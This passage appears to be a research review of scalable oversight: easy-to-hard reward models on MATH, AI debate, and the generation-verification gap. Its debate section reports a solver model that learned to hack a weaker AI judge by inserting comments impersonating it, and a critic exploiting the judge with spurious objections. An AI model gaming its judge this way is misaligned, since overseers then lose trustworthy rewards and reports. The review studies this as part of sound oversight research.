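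| Training | PRM800K: easy | PRM800K: hard | MetaMath: easy | MetaMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy questions, no evaluator | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| PPO on all questions, with evaluator | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |
| PPO on all questions, with correct answers to all | 100 | 28 | 121 | 35 |
| Iterative DPO on easy questions, with evaluator | 100 | 32 | 128 | 42 |
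| Iterative DPO on all questions, with evaluator | not reported | not reported | 118 | 28 |

The headline figure of 34.0 percent corresponds to the 170 problems in the third row for MetaMath. It beat the previous record of 33.0 percent, set by a model trained on all levels. But nearly all the improvement is on easy problems. On hard problems, PPO with the evaluator solved seven more with PRM800K and three more with MetaMath, and the standard error of a single count in this range is five or six. PPO on easy questions alone had already produced five of the seven and one of the three.

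Iterative DPO reached the same 34.0 percent without using any hard questions. When the researchers added hard questions and scored the answers with only the evaluator, the model solved 28 hard problems, fewer than before reinforcement learning began. So the evidence that the evaluator can guide training on hard problems is much weaker than the evidence that it can pick out good solutions to them.

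The fourth row shows why Sun and colleagues report plain accuracy rather than a measure like PGR. Training with correct answers at every level should give the ceiling, but it did worse on hard problems than training with answers to easy problems only. With PRM800K, the floor was 32 hard problems solved and the "ceiling" was 28, so the model that solved 39, the best result in the column, would score (39 − 32) / (28 − 32), or −1.75.

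### Easy problems as a stand-in for human supervision

The same difficulty affects the design as a whole. The experiment can show what happens when supervision runs out only if the missing supervision matters, and for the 7b generators it hardly did. Those fine-tuned on all levels solved 26 hard problems with PRM800K and 36 with MetaMath, while those fine-tuned only on easy levels solved 32 and 39. Peter Hase and colleagues likewise found, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), that generators trained on easy data do surprisingly well on hard questions. The largest drop that Sun and colleagues report is for the 34b generator with MetaMath, which scored 35.4 percent overall after training on everything and 32.2 after easy training. They suggest that lower-quality demonstrations, such as those in PRM800K, may teach a model only the format of a solution.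 If so, the model could already solve hard problems before fine-tuning, and leaving out the hard demonstrations deprived it of little.

The supervision was also less human than the abstract implies. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both much stronger than Llemma, wrote the worked solutions, which the paper calls "simulated human demonstrations". People did label the steps in PRM800K, which the 52.5 percent result uses. The 34.0 percent result uses MetaMath, where a program estimated whether each step was correct by checking how often solutions that continued from that step reached the right answer.

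Answers to the hard problems also played some part in training. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop reinforcement learning by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. If nobody could solve the hard problems, only the easy ones could be used for this decision. The effect is probably small, but the gains on hard problems are small too.

The results show that an evaluator trained on easy problems helps on hard ones, but not how close it comes to an evaluator trained with human labels at all levels. Sun and colleagues mention such an evaluator in describing their method, but they report re-ranking results only for evaluators trained on the easy levels. The six models they released on ScalableMath, their page on a model-sharing site, were also all trained on levels 1 to 3.

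Finally, Sun and colleagues left out supervision that existed, since PRM800K's annotators had also labelled steps in problems at levels 4 and 5. Llemma's pretraining text very likely included similar problems with solutions, and Burns and colleagues had the same worry about their own models. A problem beyond human ability might need kinds of steps that no easy problem contains. The results on MATH hint at this. The evaluators generalized best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability, where a solution often depends more on setting the problem up correctly than on routine manipulation.

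## 2024 to 2026: debate, and whether evaluation generalizes better than generation

Sun and his co-authors expected an evaluator trained on easy problems to stay useful on hard ones because, in their words, "evaluation is easier than generation". The phrase can mean at least three things:

- Checking a solution takes less computation than finding one.
- A model judges answers more accurately than it produces them.
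- An evaluator trained on easy tasks loses less of its ability on hard tasks than a generator does.

Sun and colleagues rely on the last of these. Even if checking solutions is easy in principle, an evaluator that failed wherever the generator did could not pick out good solutions to problems that lack human labels.

### The argument from complexity

The claim about computation has the strongest support. A computer can check almost instantly whether a route through a thousand cities stays under a length limit, but no known method quickly finds such a route in every case. Sun and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Richard Karp, who made problems of this kind famous.

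A reward model, however, learns from labelled examples which solutions tend to be right, and it need not learn the procedure that makes checking quick. Suppose every wrong solution to the easy problems contains an arithmetic error. The model could learn to judge all the easy solutions correctly by spotting those errors, and then give a high score to a solution to a hard problem that has correct arithmetic but circular reasoning.

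A model can be better at judging solutions than at solving problems without its judging generalizing better from easy problems to hard ones. For example, a model might judge 95 percent of easy solutions correctly and 60 percent of hard ones, while solving 40 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones. It judges better than it solves at both levels, but its judging accuracy drops most of the way to the 50 percent that guessing would give, while its solving rate drops by only a quarter.

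The other paper that Sun and colleagues cite for the phrase, Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996), is about learning a probability distribution. Naor's "generator" produces new items that look as if they came from the distribution. His "evaluator" computes the probability that the distribution would produce a given item, but does not judge whether an answer is correct. Naor found distributions for which learning an evaluator is feasible and learning a generator is not. Michael Kearns and colleagues had already found a case where the reverse holds, which explains the "may" in the title.

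A later theorem comes closer to what Sun needs. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao (2010) proved that if some class of concepts is hard to learn to recognize, then some class, possibly a richer one, is hard to learn to create examples of. Because the classes may differ, the theorem does not compare the two skills on a single task. It also does not cover generalizing from easy examples to hard ones.

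### Debate

Debate helps the judge on the hard task itself, so it avoids the question of whether the judge's skill carries over. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human in a zero-sum game. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the human decides which one said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

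In one of their examples, the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can test a single number but cannot count all the primes. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice can be sure of winning only if her first answer was true.

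Irving and colleagues describe the gain in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed answer handles the problems in the class NP, such as the route problem. With one objection allowed, the condition for Alice to win becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

There is an answer *x* to the question *q* for which the judge *H* sides with Alice, whatever objection *y* Bob raises. This covers some problems whose solutions the judge could not check alone. With longer debates and perfect players, a fast judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

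Perfect play may require too much computation from the honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original debate scheme assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially more.

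### Experiments with debate

Debate's early successes came from tests in which the debaters knew something that the judge did not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used reading-comprehension questions and hid the passage from the judge. According to the abstract, debate raised the share of questions answered correctly from 48 to 76 percent for weaker models and from 60 to 88 percent for people. Some of this gain probably came from debaters quoting the passage.

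Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate again beat direct answering when the judge lacked information, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. That setting is closer to Sun's, where the evaluator reads the whole problem and solution and may still misjudge the solution.

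Other researchers used debate to improve the weak supervisor in OpenAI's weak-to-strong design. An early version appeared in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024). In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers. They trained four 7-billion-parameter models on the transcripts and correct labels, then used the average of their predictions to label new questions for the larger model.

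The share of the performance gap recovered rose on all four datasets, from 30–51 percent to 56–77 percent. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On a dataset of human preferences, every model scored between 48.8 and 50.8 percent, including the one trained on correct labels. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the 70 percent recovery there means very little.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. A strong model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy acts as critic and may agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The score is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

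| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer itself: consultancy | Judge checked the answer itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

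The last two columns cover cases where the judge reached the right verdict. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain from it. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

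A critic can also do harm. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same experiments, the judge in the first pairing has a recall (the share of relevant cases it catches) of 0.875 when the critic is right and 0.466 when the critic is wrong. The critic may not be responsible for the whole drop, because questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too. When critics erred, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing faults. In training, such approvals reward flawed reasoning.

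Elasky and colleagues only measured verdicts, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model with debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used competition-style mathematics problems and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. One model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized the solution. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the rest.

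Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. She began early, and by 30 percent of the way through training she did this in about 90 percent of her solutions. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed stable. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, 4.7 points above Alice's peak without Bob, and debate closed about 45 percent of that gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because without the correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy starts to fall and stop training there.

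These results depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

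In another of their tests, Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when the reward was based on the correct answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. A model may therefore be able to recognize an error without being able to persuade a weaker supervisor to act on it. Sun's method avoids this difficulty because its evaluator assigns the reward directly, but it does not give anyone an argument to examine.

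### Whether models judge better than they solve

Elasky and colleagues also compared how well each debater judged answers with how well it solved problems. The models solved between 60 and 74 percent of problems and judged between 76 and 91 percent of answers correctly. These ranges are not directly comparable, because guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no judgments right but almost no programs. Every debater scored higher at judging than at solving, including the two whose debates did not help the judge, so this advantage was not enough to make a model a useful critic.

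Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap, and they do not all measure it in the same way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the two accuracies as

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}} = \mathbf{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)\right], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{ver}} = \mathbf{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x, \{y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(n)}\}) = y^*\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, $y^*$ the correct answer, *y* a single attempt, and *f* a verifier that picks one of *n* attempts. The gap is positive when the second number is larger. It was positive on three test sets in experiments that used majority voting as the verifier. But majority voting only counts answers, without examining them. A positive gap therefore shows that correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, which is useful for training but is not evidence that the model can recognize a correct answer.

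The advantage of evaluation over generation is less dependable for facts. A model can check a program by working through an example, but it can hardly check the date of a battle without having learned it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found no gap between the two abilities for one model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts found a robust gap, but only over a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. It also cites cases in which models generate better than they verify.

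### Whether easy training carries over to hard tasks

Most research on easy-to-hard generalization has tested generators. Peter Hase and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without any training examples:

$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

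They used science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions and defined difficulty in several ways, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Their main model, Llama-2-70b, usually recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap, often from ten or fewer examples in the prompt. On college-level science, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent and third-grade examples 57 percent. When hard data had twice as many wrong labels as easy data, easy data could be the better choice once the error rates reached about 20 percent for hard data and 10 percent for easy data.

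If generators lose so little, evaluators have little room to do better. One of the training methods in the study was close to an evaluator, a simple classifier that scored each answer choice from the model's internal state. Hase and colleagues report that their findings held across training methods, including this one. That suggests evaluators generalize about as well as generators, at least on multiple-choice questions, where producing an answer and judging one are nearly the same task.

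Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They took difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model whose ability θ equals a question's difficulty β has an even chance of answering correctly. Kordi and colleagues sorted six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit faded at more distant levels, where models sometimes did worse than before training.

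They say this challenges both Hase's results and Sun's. One reason they give for the disagreement is that human ratings poorly predict which problems are hard for models. On MATH, the number of steps in a solution barely correlated with difficulty for models. Sun and colleagues relied on human ratings, but their generator solved far fewer of the problems rated hard, so the ratings at least partly reflected difficulty for that model. Some of the training sets may also have been too small, since a tenth of the smallest dataset is about 76 questions.

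More importantly, Kordi and colleagues trained only generators, by supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues had already written that generators trained this way on easy tasks often fail on hard ones, and had proposed evaluators as the remedy. Their claim therefore includes weak generalization in generators. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) also tested generators rather than evaluators, but its results are consistent with that part of the claim. Models trained on small graph problems improved on larger ones with every method tested except plain fine-tuning, and a reinforcement learning method did best.

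The other half of the claim rests mainly on Sun's own re-ranking results, in which the evaluator added slightly more hard problems than easy ones to those majority voting had solved. However, majority voting with the 34b models had left 193 hard problems unsolved and only 75 easy ones, so the evaluator solved about 19 percent of the remaining easy problems and 8 percent of the remaining hard ones. Part of that difference must come from hard problems for which none of the 1,024 attempts was right, since no evaluator could have selected a correct answer to those. The gains show that the evaluator was still useful on hard problems, but not how much accuracy it had lost or whether a generator loses more.

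### Formal checkers

Sun's example of hard tasks without labels is the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians can verify a solution to one of these without a learned evaluator by writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

People then have to trust Lean's rules and confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they wanted, which is far less work than following a long proof. The argument from complexity applies almost literally here, because Lean checks easy and hard proofs by the same fixed procedure.

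A proof verified in Lean is no evidence that learned evaluators generalize, because Lean does not learn to check proofs from easier examples. Formal checkers also cannot determine whether a program is safe in every sense that matters to its users, or whether a research plan is good. To test Sun's claim on research plans, someone could train an evaluator on pairs of plans where experts clearly agree on which is better, then test it on pairs where they disagree, by carrying out both plans and measuring which worked better.
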